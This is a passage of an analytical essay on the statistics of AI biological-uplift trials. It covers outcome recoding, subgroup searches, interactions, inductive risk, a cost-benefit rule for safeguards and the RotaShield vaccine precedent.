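Automated scoring removes some human inconsistency, but a badly designed scorer will repeat the same mistake on every answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the scorer for one of its biology tests may reject approaches that would work and pass some that would not.

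### Measuring laboratory results

Active Site largely avoided the problem of style by measuring physical results. Instruments counted living cells and measured how much virus participants had produced, and a sequencing company read the DNA they had assembled. Participants submitted samples under secret identification codes. Two coordinators who knew which arm each participant was in collected the samples but did not assess them. The team mixed samples from both arms before testing, so the assessors could not infer the arm from when a sample arrived.

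Instruments make errors too, and people still have to decide what counts as success. After the participants had finished, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. They explained that participants had received only small quantities of one material, and set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve. They made the change before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the threshold to favor AI. But the change affected how many people passed, and the main result depended on only nine people who completed the core sequence.

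### Recoding a step in the Active Site trial

Researchers also have to code what participants did along the way, sorting it into categories such as right and wrong. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND found that this coding had hidden many mistakes in one part of the trial. For the molecular cloning task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a method for joining them before they began the laboratory work. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. The trial's original coding counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but only 12 completed the task, which made it look as if participants knew what to do but lacked the practical skill.

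Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person used in the last attempt. Only 33 people had used a correct combination, and four of these had used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The new coding raised the success rate among those who chose correctly from 21% to 41%.

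Some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill may therefore have started with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI arm's success rate would have been about 32% instead of 16%, a broad gain rather than one limited to a few standouts.

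But 41% is probably too high for this purpose. Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper estimate, since nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the laboratory anyway. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more capable. With only 29 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

Using the last attempt can also raise the success rate among people counted as choosing the right combination. Someone might have started with the right combination, failed because of poor technique, and then switched to a wrong one. The new coding would count that person as having chosen wrongly, which removes a practical failure from that group.

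Rodriguez and colleagues devised this coding after the trial's results were public and picked a step where they expected AI to be particularly useful. Their evidence is fairly objective, because a notebook entry leaves less room for opinion than a quality score. It is good evidence that the original coding was too generous, but it doesn't change the comparison between the arms. The same 12 people in the AI arm still succeeded, compared with 14 of the 76 in the control arm.

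The 41% excludes everyone who never requested materials or who chose wrongly, while the control arm's 18% includes them, so comparing the two does not show that the trial hid a large gain. To compare the arms fairly, researchers would have to apply the same exclusions to both and code each person's choices without knowing who had succeeded.

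## Checking for searches made after the results were known

Someone who believes that a few participants gained a great deal from AI will tend to look for them. They might compare the arms among women, engineers, or people who had used AI before. If they compare enough groups, at least one will usually seem to have gained, even if AI helped nobody.

### How a search finds responders who aren't there

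If AI has no effect, twenty independent tests at the usual cut-off of 0.05 have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20). About half of false alarms will suggest that AI did harm, but the chance of at least one false gain is still 40%.

An analyst can easily find twenty groups to test. Six yes-or-no facts about each participant define 12 groups when used one at a time and another 60 when combined in pairs. Because these groups overlap, a false alarm is less likely than in 72 independent tests, but the analyst still has many chances to find one.

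The false alarms also look impressive. In a trial with 76 people per arm, like Active Site's, an average gain must be at least about 0.32 standard deviations to be significant. In a subgroup with 19 people per arm, it must be at least about 0.66. The only significant gains that a search through small subgroups can find are therefore large ones, which is what someone looking for tail uplift hopes to see.

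### One test, chosen after looking

The same problem can arise when the analyst runs only one test. An analyst might look at the results for five separate subgroups of equal size, test only the one with the widest gap between the arms, and truthfully report having run a single test. The chance of a false alarm is still about 23%, the same as for testing all five, because the widest gap will be significant whenever any of the five would have been.

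An analyst has to decide whom to exclude, where to set the threshold for success and whether to count partial success, and often doesn't notice making these choices. Each choice may be sensible, but the p-value is too low if the analyst would have chosen differently given different scores. Statisticians call these choices forking paths. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a mocking example in which a researcher, disappointed by a p-value of 0.14, splits the participants by their fathers' ages and gets 0.048.

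### Significant in one group but not in the other

Suppose a study estimates that AI raises scores by 10 points among regular AI users and by 5 points among everyone else, each with a standard error (typical sampling error) of 4 points. The p-values are about 0.01 and 0.21, so only the first gain is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. There is still little evidence that the groups gained different amounts. The estimates differ by 5 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which gives a p-value of 0.38.

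An effect can easily be significant in only one half of a trial's participants even when everyone gains equally. In that case, if the full trial has 80% power to detect the average effect, an analysis of either half alone has only about 50% power. The effect will therefore be significant in one half and not the other about half the time.

In Active Site's trial, each additional standard deviation on a nonverbal reasoning test multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by 1.95 in the control arm and by 1.84 in the AI arm. These effects are almost the same, and when Hong and colleagues tested the difference directly, they got a p-value of 0.90. But the relationship was statistically significant in the control arm (p = 0.020) and not in the AI arm (p = 0.075), so a careless reader could conclude that AI makes reasoning ability less important.

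### Why tests of a difference need so many people

Statisticians call a difference between the effects in two groups an interaction. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why most trials are too small to find one. Suppose *N* people take part, half of them with AI, and each arm is split evenly between two kinds of people. If scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, the argument runs as follows:

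1. The average effect is the difference between two averages, each from *N*/2 people. Its standard error is 2*σ*/√*N*.
2. The interaction is the effect in one group minus the effect in the other, so it involves four averages, each from *N*/4 people. Its standard error is 4*σ*/√*N*, which is twice as large.
3. Assume that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. For example, one group gains 15 points and the other gains 25.
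4. The interaction is then half as large and has twice the error, so it is four times harder to distinguish from noise. Because the error shrinks with the square root of *N*, making up for this takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect would have about 10% power to detect this interaction. In the few trials where the interaction reached significance, the estimate would average more than three times the true value.

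The factor of 16 depends on the third step, which is an assumption about the world. Gelman (2023) explains the argument at greater length and works through other cases.

| Gain in one half | Gain in the other half | Average gain | Interaction | People needed, compared with detecting the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as many |
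| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same number |

Tail uplift is more extreme than any of these cases. Suppose only 5% of people gain from AI, and researchers can identify them in advance. The average spreads their gain across twenty times as many people, which makes the average effect hard to detect. By the same reasoning as Gelman's, detecting the interaction would take only about one-nineteenth as many people as detecting the average gain. Small trials don't get the full benefit, because 5% of 100 participants is only five people. Still, someone who argues for tail uplift and can say in advance who the responders are has a much easier claim to prove. This advantage disappears if they pick out the 5% by looking at the participants' scores.

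### The subgroups in Active Site's trial

Hong and colleagues properly registered a plan for most of their subgroup analyses after the trial had started but before the people analyzing the data knew who was in which arm. The plan covered nonverbal reasoning, previous biology experience and previous AI experience. They later added analyses of how much participants used AI and YouTube. All the subgroup analyses concern cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks.

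Overall, AI multiplied the odds of succeeding at cell culture by about 1.8. The table shows the factor by which that multiplier changed with each additional standard deviation of a characteristic. A figure above 1 means that people with more of that characteristic gained more from AI.

| Characteristic | Change in AI's effect | 95% confidence interval | p-value | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
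| Nonverbal reasoning | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Biology experience | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 | Yes |
| AI experience | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 | Yes |
| YouTube searches | × 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.65 | 0.38 | No |

None of the interactions was significant, but the intervals are wide enough that AI's effect could have more than doubled, or fallen by more than half, with each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability. A rough calculation shows that if the researchers had split the participants into two equal groups, AI's effect on the success rate would have had to differ between them by about 30 percentage points to be significant, and by about 43 points for the trial to have 80% power. A 43-point difference could mean a gain of 35 points in one group and a loss of eight in the other.

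The result for AI experience is the most useful. If skilled AI users gained most, the estimate should be well above 1, but it is 0.57, and the upper end of its interval is 1.16. This is some evidence that experienced users did not gain much more than others, at least on this task. The evidence is not strong, because participants rated their own experience and everyone had received four hours of AI training before the trial.

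Only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, which came at the end of the study. Eight weeks with a chatbot probably didn't change anyone's score much, but the analysis leaves out most of the people who quit. Researchers who want to know whether a trait affects how much people gain should measure it before assigning participants to arms.

### Grouping people by what they did during the trial

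Unlike age and experience, how often people attend and how much they use AI can depend on which arm they are assigned to, so grouping people by attendance or AI use can undo the randomization.

Suppose AI has no effect on success, and 60 of the 100 people in each arm would succeed. In the control arm, all 40 people who would fail stay until the end. In the AI arm, 15 of the 40 who would fail get frustrated with the chatbot and quit. Among the people who stayed, the success rate is 60% in the control arm and 71% in the AI arm, and the 11-point difference comes entirely from leaving out the people who quit.

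Active Site's only significant difference in a task's success rate was in cell culture, and its significance depended on which participants were counted. Among everyone randomized, 69% of the AI arm and 55% of the control arm succeeded (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also analyzed a per-protocol group, the participants who followed the study plan, mainly by attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 51 of 64 people in the AI arm (80%) and 40 of 64 in the control arm (63%) succeeded (p = 0.025).

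The researchers had planned this as a supporting analysis, so they didn't choose it after seeing the results. The attendance restriction doesn't seem to have distorted it much. It removed 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, including two from each arm who had succeeded at cell culture. Still, similar numbers don't guarantee that the people removed from each arm were alike. The definition also admitted anyone who finished all five tasks early, whatever their attendance, so a participant could qualify by succeeding.

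The p-value of 0.025 is also weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. Cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests, arguing that each task measures a separate skill. That is reasonable if the reader was interested in cell culture before seeing the results. But someone who wants to know whether AI helped with anything, and picks cell culture because it had the best result, has searched through the outcomes. With four independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 19%.

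Comparisons between heavy and light users of AI are harder to interpret, because participants chose how much to use it. Total use in Active Site's trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. Each standard deviation of AI use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. For image uploads, the figure was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

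Hong and colleagues say this argues against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more AI use leads to more success, but it is only weak evidence against one. Heavy use may have helped people, while those who were struggling also asked the AI more questions, and the two effects could have canceled out. A positive link between use and success would have been just as ambiguous, because diligent people may use AI more and also be more likely to succeed without it.

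*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices who deferred more to the AI did better. Deferring may have helped them, or they may have deferred most on questions where the AI's answer was obviously good.

### What the top half of a group can show

That study, by Scale AI and SecureBio, found a large average effect, unlike Active Site's. Its 57 novices worked in two cohorts with different designs. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, usually on one coding or design task each. The other ten answered many written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone in a fixed pattern. As in other crossover designs, they could use what they had learned from the AI on the next question, which would make the gain from AI look smaller.

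Novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, at over 17% compared with about 5%. The study describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI arm did better on seven of the eight question sets, so the gain is visible without searching through subgroups. However, the ten people in the second cohort appear to have supplied most of the answers, judging by the number of people the researchers allotted to each question, so the result depends heavily on how typical those ten are.

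The study's main chart compares the average scores of novices with AI, novices without it, experts, and AI working alone. It also marks the average for the top 50% of performers in each group. The top half of any group scores higher on average than the whole group, by about 0.8 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve, so comparing the best half of the AI-assisted novices with all of the experts would be unfair. As a whole group, AI-assisted novices beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, but even this comparison favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had at least an hour and a half.

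Comparing the top half of one arm with the top half of the other is fairer, because the same rule selects both. If AI gave everyone the same gain, the gap between the top halves would match the gap between the two arms' overall averages. A wider gap between the top halves could be a sign that AI helped the best performers most.

A larger gap among top scorers could also come from the scoring. Suppose each person answers one question, and 5% of the control arm and 17% of the AI arm get it right. Everyone in the bottom half of each arm scores zero, so the averages for the top halves are 10% and 34%. The gap doubles from 12 points to 24 only because the calculation drops half of each arm and keeps all the correct answers.

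The top half of a group is also a very broad tail. In the invented trial with ten people per arm, the top halves average 62.2 with AI and 56.4 without it, a gap of 5.8 points. Two unusually high scorers in the AI arm produce all of that gap, and the other three people in its top half score below their counterparts in the control arm. Readers can't tell from the chart whether half the participants gained or only one or two gained a great deal.

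Readers can also find patterns across the question sets. Scale AI writes in its summary that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. But the longest task, a virology exercise that took up to 13 hours, is the one where the AI arm scored slightly lower, 0.53 compared with 0.58. The researchers suggest that AI made little difference because they had given participants the key scientific paper. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and only 15 people attempted the task. They could test it by giving the paper to a random half of the participants in a new trial.

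### The team that stood out at RAND

In an early uplift study by the policy research organization RAND, one team did strikingly well. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three people to plan a hypothetical attack. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, one also had language model A, and one also had language model B. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the biology and security scores.

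| Scenario | Internet only | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64), with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points. Walsh points out that the same difference could have been significant with many more participants, but it would then have been evidence that AI made the plans worse.

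Someone searching this table for uplift would find it in scenario 4, where both AI teams beat the internet team. If AI made no difference, the internet team would come last in a given scenario one time in three, so it would come last in at least one of the four about 80% of the time. Mouton and colleagues suspect that the internet team in scenario 4 simply did badly. It was the only team to spend the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise. But they can't rule out that both models helped more with the biology in that scenario.

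The highest-scoring of the 15 plans in RAND's study came from a team outside the main comparison. RAND ran three additional teams on scenario 3, all with AI. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The researchers added the third after noticing that other teams were getting little useful help from the models. Its members were highly experienced with language models but lacked experience in biology or operations. They scored 5.24, almost double the average of the two regular AI teams on the same scenario.

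This looks like a skilled team that gained a great deal from AI, but there was no equally skilled team with only the internet to compare it with. The team also worked later than the others, so four experts scored its plan instead of eight, and the plan did not go through the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would lower its score from 5.24 to about 4.7, below the 5.11 from scenario 2. Even a score of 5.24 means that a plan had several flaws on RAND's scale.

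Mouton and colleagues examined the team's chat logs and talked to its members. They concluded that the team's skill with language models did not explain its performance, and that its biology score came mainly from careful reading of academic papers. More generally, they judged that a team's make-up seemed to affect its score more than access to a language model did. Consistent with this view, the scores of the three teams that used model B on scenario 3 ranged from 1.25 to 5.24.

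But this explanation is also post hoc. The researchers had recruited the team for its skill with language models and credited its success to its reading only after it did well. The three teams also differed in several ways, and only one team of each kind used model B. The study gives good reason to think that who is on a team matters a great deal, but it can't show which of the members' qualities mattered or whether such a team would have done as well without AI.

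### Why it is still worth searching

The best reply to this objection is that people usually notice rare responders by exploring the data. Before the first trials, nobody could have listed every trait that might make someone unusually good at using AI. If researchers looked only at outcomes they had planned to examine, they could miss a dangerous group that was visible in the data. Gelman similarly writes that the difficulty of estimating interactions is no reason to ignore them or assume that they are zero. He objects when researchers treat a noisy interaction as a firm result, especially when they turn to it because the average effect disappointed them.

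Researchers can test a hypothesis from an exploratory analysis on new people. They would name the subgroup, outcome and comparison in advance, recruit new participants from that subgroup, and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. RAND's standout participant suggests at least two hypotheses, one about people skilled with language models and another about people good at reading scientific papers.

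A new trial filters out most false leads. Suppose only one in ten of the subgroups that a search turns up is real. On average, a trial with 80% power will confirm 80% of the real ones, while only 2.5% of the false ones will show a significant gain. About 78% of the subgroups that pass will therefore be real. The number of groups searched at first affects this result only because a wider search may turn up a lower share of real ones.

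If researchers plan the new trial around the gain found in a search, it will probably be too small. The search favored large gains, so the estimate is probably too high. If the true gain is a third of the estimate, the trial will have only a ninth of the participants it needs, and it will probably fail to detect the subgroup's gain even though that gain is real.

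## Weighing the cost of dismissing a real but rare effect

All five objections help readers avoid false positives, which means believing in effects that don't exist. Readers who apply them strictly will also dismiss some real effects, which are false negatives. A defender of tail uplift can reply that false negatives do far more harm in this field. A company that adds an unnecessary safeguard gives some biologists worse answers for a while, but leaving out a necessary one could lead to a great many deaths.

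OpenAI made this argument in its 2024 study of GPT-4. It observed that many modern statistical methods aim mainly to limit false positives, and warned that false negatives may be much more harmful in assessing how dangerous a model is. The company intended the study as a tripwire, an early warning that a model needed more caution and testing, and false negatives would make that warning unreliable. Marcus argued that a single malicious expert who succeeded in creating a deadly pathogen would be enough, so he was not reassured that few participants reached OpenAI's threshold.

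### How the cut-off trades one error for the other

Researchers can make false negatives rarer without recruiting more people by relaxing the cut-off for significance, but this makes false positives more common. The table shows this trade-off for a one-sided test of the average score in a trial with 25 people per arm, as in OpenAI's study.

| Cut-off | Chance of a false positive if AI has no effect | Chance of a false negative if AI adds 0.4 standard deviations |
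|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 29% |

The first row uses a cut-off corrected for 50 tests, which makes the trial almost certain to miss a gain of this size. The second row uses the conventional cut-off, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer it to the one in the third.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that choosing whether to accept a hypothesis is partly an ethical decision. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and the strength required depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

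Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. False positives in these studies lead to too much regulation, which costs industry money, and false negatives lead to too little, which harms public health. Toxicologists typically gave each dose to about 50 rats. If a dose causes cancer in one rat in 100, there is about a 61% chance that it causes none in a group of 50, and a significance test has almost no chance of detecting the effect. A two-year study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million, so toxicologists couldn't easily solve the problem with larger samples. Trials of AI have the same difficulty detecting uplift that occurs in only 1% of people.

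### Keeping the evidence separate from the stakes

In the classic reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can estimate how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences. The same evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might justify giving it to monkeys but not to children, so no single standard of proof suits every use of the result. Similarly, a 10% chance of tail uplift might justify monitoring how people use a model but not withdrawing it.

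Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who assigns a probability to a hypothesis has already accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is correct. Douglas adds the more practical objection that researchers make judgments long before anyone calculates a probability, and that the people who use the result never see those judgments. For example, when seven pathologists re-examined liver slides from one of the dioxin studies, they disagreed about which growths were cancerous and had to vote.

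The equivalent in an uplift trial is a grader deciding whether a borderline plan would work. Passing every doubtful plan, because missing a dangerous one would be worse, may be right for an early-warning system. But this inflates the pass rate, so readers who don't know about the policy will overestimate how many participants could have succeeded.

MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, objects that the argument from inductive risk treats risk assessment as a series of significance tests, which is a poor model of the work. Jeffrey's proposed division is mostly right for uplift trials. High stakes can be a good reason to act on weak evidence, but they don't make the evidence stronger. Four experts with GPT-4 and one without it reached OpenAI's threshold, and that result was as likely to be luck as it would have been if the task had been harmless.

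### A rule for deciding whether to act

Jeffrey's approach leads to a simple rule, which is to adopt a safeguard if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

- *q* is the probability that the tail effect is real.
- *d* is how much the safeguard lowers the chance of disaster if the effect is real.
- *L* is the loss that the disaster would cause.
- *C* is the cost of the safeguard.

The left side is the loss that the safeguard prevents on average. The rule assumes that the safeguard does no good if the effect isn't real, and that a 1% chance of losing $100 is as bad as losing $1 for certain. People who are especially averse to catastrophes would give *L* extra weight.

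The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues provide rough figures for *d* and *L*. In the survey, a major outbreak was one that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate of the risk of such an outbreak was 0.7% if a repeat trial had 25% success in the AI arm and 5% in the control arm, compared with 0.3% if only 5% of participants finished and 1.3% if half did. A fivefold uplift therefore went with roughly a doubling of the risk.

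On these figures, each percentage-point increase in the share of novices who can finish corresponds to about 0.02 percentage points of extra risk, or one chance in 5,000. Suppose AI enables 1% of novices to finish and a safeguard would remove half of the extra risk. Then *d* is one in 10,000 per year. If *L* is $1 trillion, *d* × *L* is $100 million a year, and if *q* is 20%, the safeguard is worth up to $20 million a year.

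This probably makes *d* too large. A forecaster who learned that AI had multiplied novices' success by five would also conclude that AI had become more capable in general, and might raise the estimate for reasons that this safeguard wouldn't address. The forecasters also considered large gains, and nobody asked them about a gain confined to one novice in 100.

### What a null result changes

When a trial finds no sign of an effect, researchers call it a null result. To see how much a null result should lower *q*, suppose that we start with a 20% probability that 1% of novices are responders, and an 80% probability that none are. A trial then gives AI to 77 people and finds no responder. If responders exist, the chance of this result is 46%. If they don't exist, it is certain. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

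*q* = (0.20 × 0.46) / (0.20 × 0.46 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.10.

The null result cuts *q* in half, which lowers the safeguard's maximum value from $20 million a year to about $10 million. A safeguard that costs $15 million a year is then no longer worth adopting, but one that costs $5 million still is. A trial would have to find no responders among about 155 people with AI to bring *q* down to 5%, and none among about 320 to bring it down to 1%.

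This calculation overstates the strength of the trial's evidence, because it assumes that the researchers could recognize a responder if they had one, and Hong and colleagues could not. Their actual result was only about 1.2 times as likely if AI made no difference as it was under the 1% claim, so it lowers *q* from 20% to about 17%.

A null result may also deserve less weight because, according to METR, trials may understate what AI can do in the real world. Participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. If only half of the eventual responders showed their gain during a trial, the chance of seeing no such gain among 77 people would rise from 46% to 68%. A null result would then lower *q* only to about 15%, even if the trial detected every gain that appeared.

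But METR also warns that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate real effects. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and all the materials, and some of the models had their biological safeguards removed. Someone working alone would lack these advantages. METR thinks that the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from the models' test scores, but that policymakers should not rely on trials alone.

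The forecasters revised their estimates by about as much as this arithmetic would imply. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results best, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Six lowered their estimate, eight did not change it and one raised it.

### A vaccine that regulators stopped on weak evidence

Drug safety offers a precedent for acting before a trial has shown harm. In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes what followed.

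In the trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated children developed intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction, as did one of 4,633 in the control group. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. The manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect, and an advisory committee asked for monitoring.

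By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases among vaccinated infants, after about 1.5 million doses. Twelve of these infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, fewer than the 14 to 16 that CDC estimated would do so by chance. But people report only some cases, so the true number could have been much higher.

Early figures from two other sources also suggested a higher risk after vaccination. At a health insurer in California, the rate among infants vaccinated in the previous week was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 50), but that estimate depended on a single sick infant. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was 292 cases per 100,000 infant-years, compared with a normal rate of about 51 in New York. CDC acknowledged that neither study had enough statistical power and that none of the evidence was conclusive, but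 it still advised doctors to postpone the vaccine until November.

The delay carried little risk, because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away and CDC expected better data before then. In October, the advisory committee concluded that the vaccine did raise the risk, and CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* (1999) announced that it no longer recommended RotaShield for American infants. CDC later estimated the extra risk at one or two cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, according to its page *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. A trial would need nearly 118,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from two to four cases per 10,000. The trials before licensing had fewer than 15,000 children altogether.

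### Where the comparison with drug safety fails

RotaShield is a good precedent for acting before proof, but a poor one for acting on a few high scores. The 15 infants had suffered the harm that CDC wanted to prevent, while a participant who writes an excellent plan has not harmed anyone. Doctors had also confirmed every infant's case by X-ray.

CDC also knew how common the condition normally was, and could see that most of the infants fell ill three to seven days after a dose. Doctors may be quicker to report an illness that soon follows a vaccination, but the timing was still a clue, and researchers could check it within months because so many infants had received the vaccine.

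No such data exist for biological attacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer in 2026 that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. With so few attacks, researchers can't reliably estimate the normal rate, and might not notice for many years if AI raised it.

A defender could argue that this difference supports precaution. All 15 infants recovered, and CDC could wait for case reports because each case did limited harm. If the first case were a pandemic, a report would come too late. This is a fair point about *L*, but it doesn't help estimate *q*.

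Withdrawing RotaShield also had a downside. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, an article on rotavirus vaccines in poorer countries, calls the withdrawal prudent for the United States, where rotavirus killed only 20 to 60 people a year. But it argues that not testing and deploying the vaccine further in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths. That figure depends on how many children the vaccine would have reached and how well it would have worked for them. CDC estimated that rotavirus killed about 600,000 children a year worldwide, or roughly 45 of every 10,000 born. Preventing a small fraction of those deaths would have outweighed one or two bowel obstructions per 10,000. CDC also cautioned that its committee's decision might not suit countries where the disease was more common.

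Health authorities accepted a small risk of intussusception with the next two rotavirus vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that the trials could not have detected a risk below one in 10,000, and that later monitoring in several countries found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. The authorities had estimates of both the harm and the benefits, and they kept recommending the vaccines because the benefits were larger.

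### Where precaution should end

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the skeptic's case. It reviewed the studies then available, including those by OpenAI and RAND, and concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. It quoted Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and called for research on every stage of an attack, including materials and laboratory skill, instead of information alone. It also said that dismissing the possibility that AI could add to the risk would be irresponsible.

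Part of that argument was weak even in 2024. Peppin and colleagues inferred from non-significant results that the models didn't meaningfully raise the risk, but the studies were too small to support this. Their evidence summary is also out of date, since newer models have produced large gains on written and computer-based tasks. Their request for evidence about more than access to information has held up better, because Active Site later found that models with excellent test scores gave novices much less help in a laboratory. In 2026, Transformer still described the warnings of catastrophe as resting on limited evidence.

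Skeptics can also object that a policy of acting on every tail a trial has failed to exclude would never end. If none of 300 people with AI is a responder, that is strong evidence against a claim that 1% of people are responders, but only weak evidence against a claim of 0.1%. Jeffrey noticed that a large enough prize can justify acting on a very improbable hypothesis, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward justifies living as if God exists. Similarly, a large enough catastrophe can justify safeguards even if it is very improbable.

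Applying the decision rule consistently avoids this problem. When responders are rarer, fewer malicious people can be among them, so *d* shrinks too. The table continues the earlier example, with the same 20% starting probability for each claim and a trial with no responders among 77 people.

| Claimed share of responders | *q* after the null result | *d* × *L*, per year | Most the safeguard is worth, per year |
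|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| 0.1% | 19% | $10 million | $1.9 million |
| 0.01% | 20% | $1 million | $0.2 million |

The skeptic is right that the null result hardly affects claims of rarer effects. But the safeguard is worth less as the claimed effect gets rarer. Even if we were certain that one novice in 10,000 was a responder, it would be worth no more than $1 million a year. Precaution becomes unlimited only when people hold the size of the catastrophe fixed without considering how much a rarer effect adds to its probability.

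A harder objection is that the inputs are guesses. Before the forecasters saw the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. If *d* varies in proportion to that risk, the $10 million in the first row could be anything from about $170,000 to $33 million. A company can't use the rule to decide whether to spend $5 million when reasonable inputs give opposite answers. It can still use the rule to identify the disagreement, which here is mostly about the risk of an outbreak and has little to do with the trial. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the results and one another's estimates, though people who see each other's answers may converge without becoming more accurate.

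*C* is easy to underestimate as well, because much of it falls on legitimate biologists. Suppose people send a model 10 million biology questions, ten of them malicious, and a filter wrongly blocks one harmless question in 1,000. It will block about 10,000 harmless questions to stop at most ten malicious ones. Some measures would burden biologists far more. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, suggested to Transformer that developers leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of a model's training data. He accepted that this would make models less useful for some research but suspected that the tradeoff was worth it.

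Manheim and Batalis both think that most of the best ways to reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is useful whether or not AI helps a few people a great deal, so its benefit doesn't depend on the uncertain *q*. A safeguard on an AI model can therefore satisfy *q* × *d* × *L* > *C* and still be a worse use of the money than screening.

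### What AI companies did in 2025

The leading companies added safeguards without waiting for proof that they were necessary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to prevent its theft, though it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time required these protections if a model reached a certain level of capability, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below that level, so a null result from a small trial would not be enough to avoid them.

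This policy had limits. Anthropic had earlier concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need the protections, and it reserved the right to relax them for Opus 4 if further testing showed they were unnecessary. It aimed the filters at extended help with weapons, not at single facts that anyone can look up, and acknowledged that they might block some legitimate questions. Transformer reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it justified the same level of protection by the model's demonstrated abilities.

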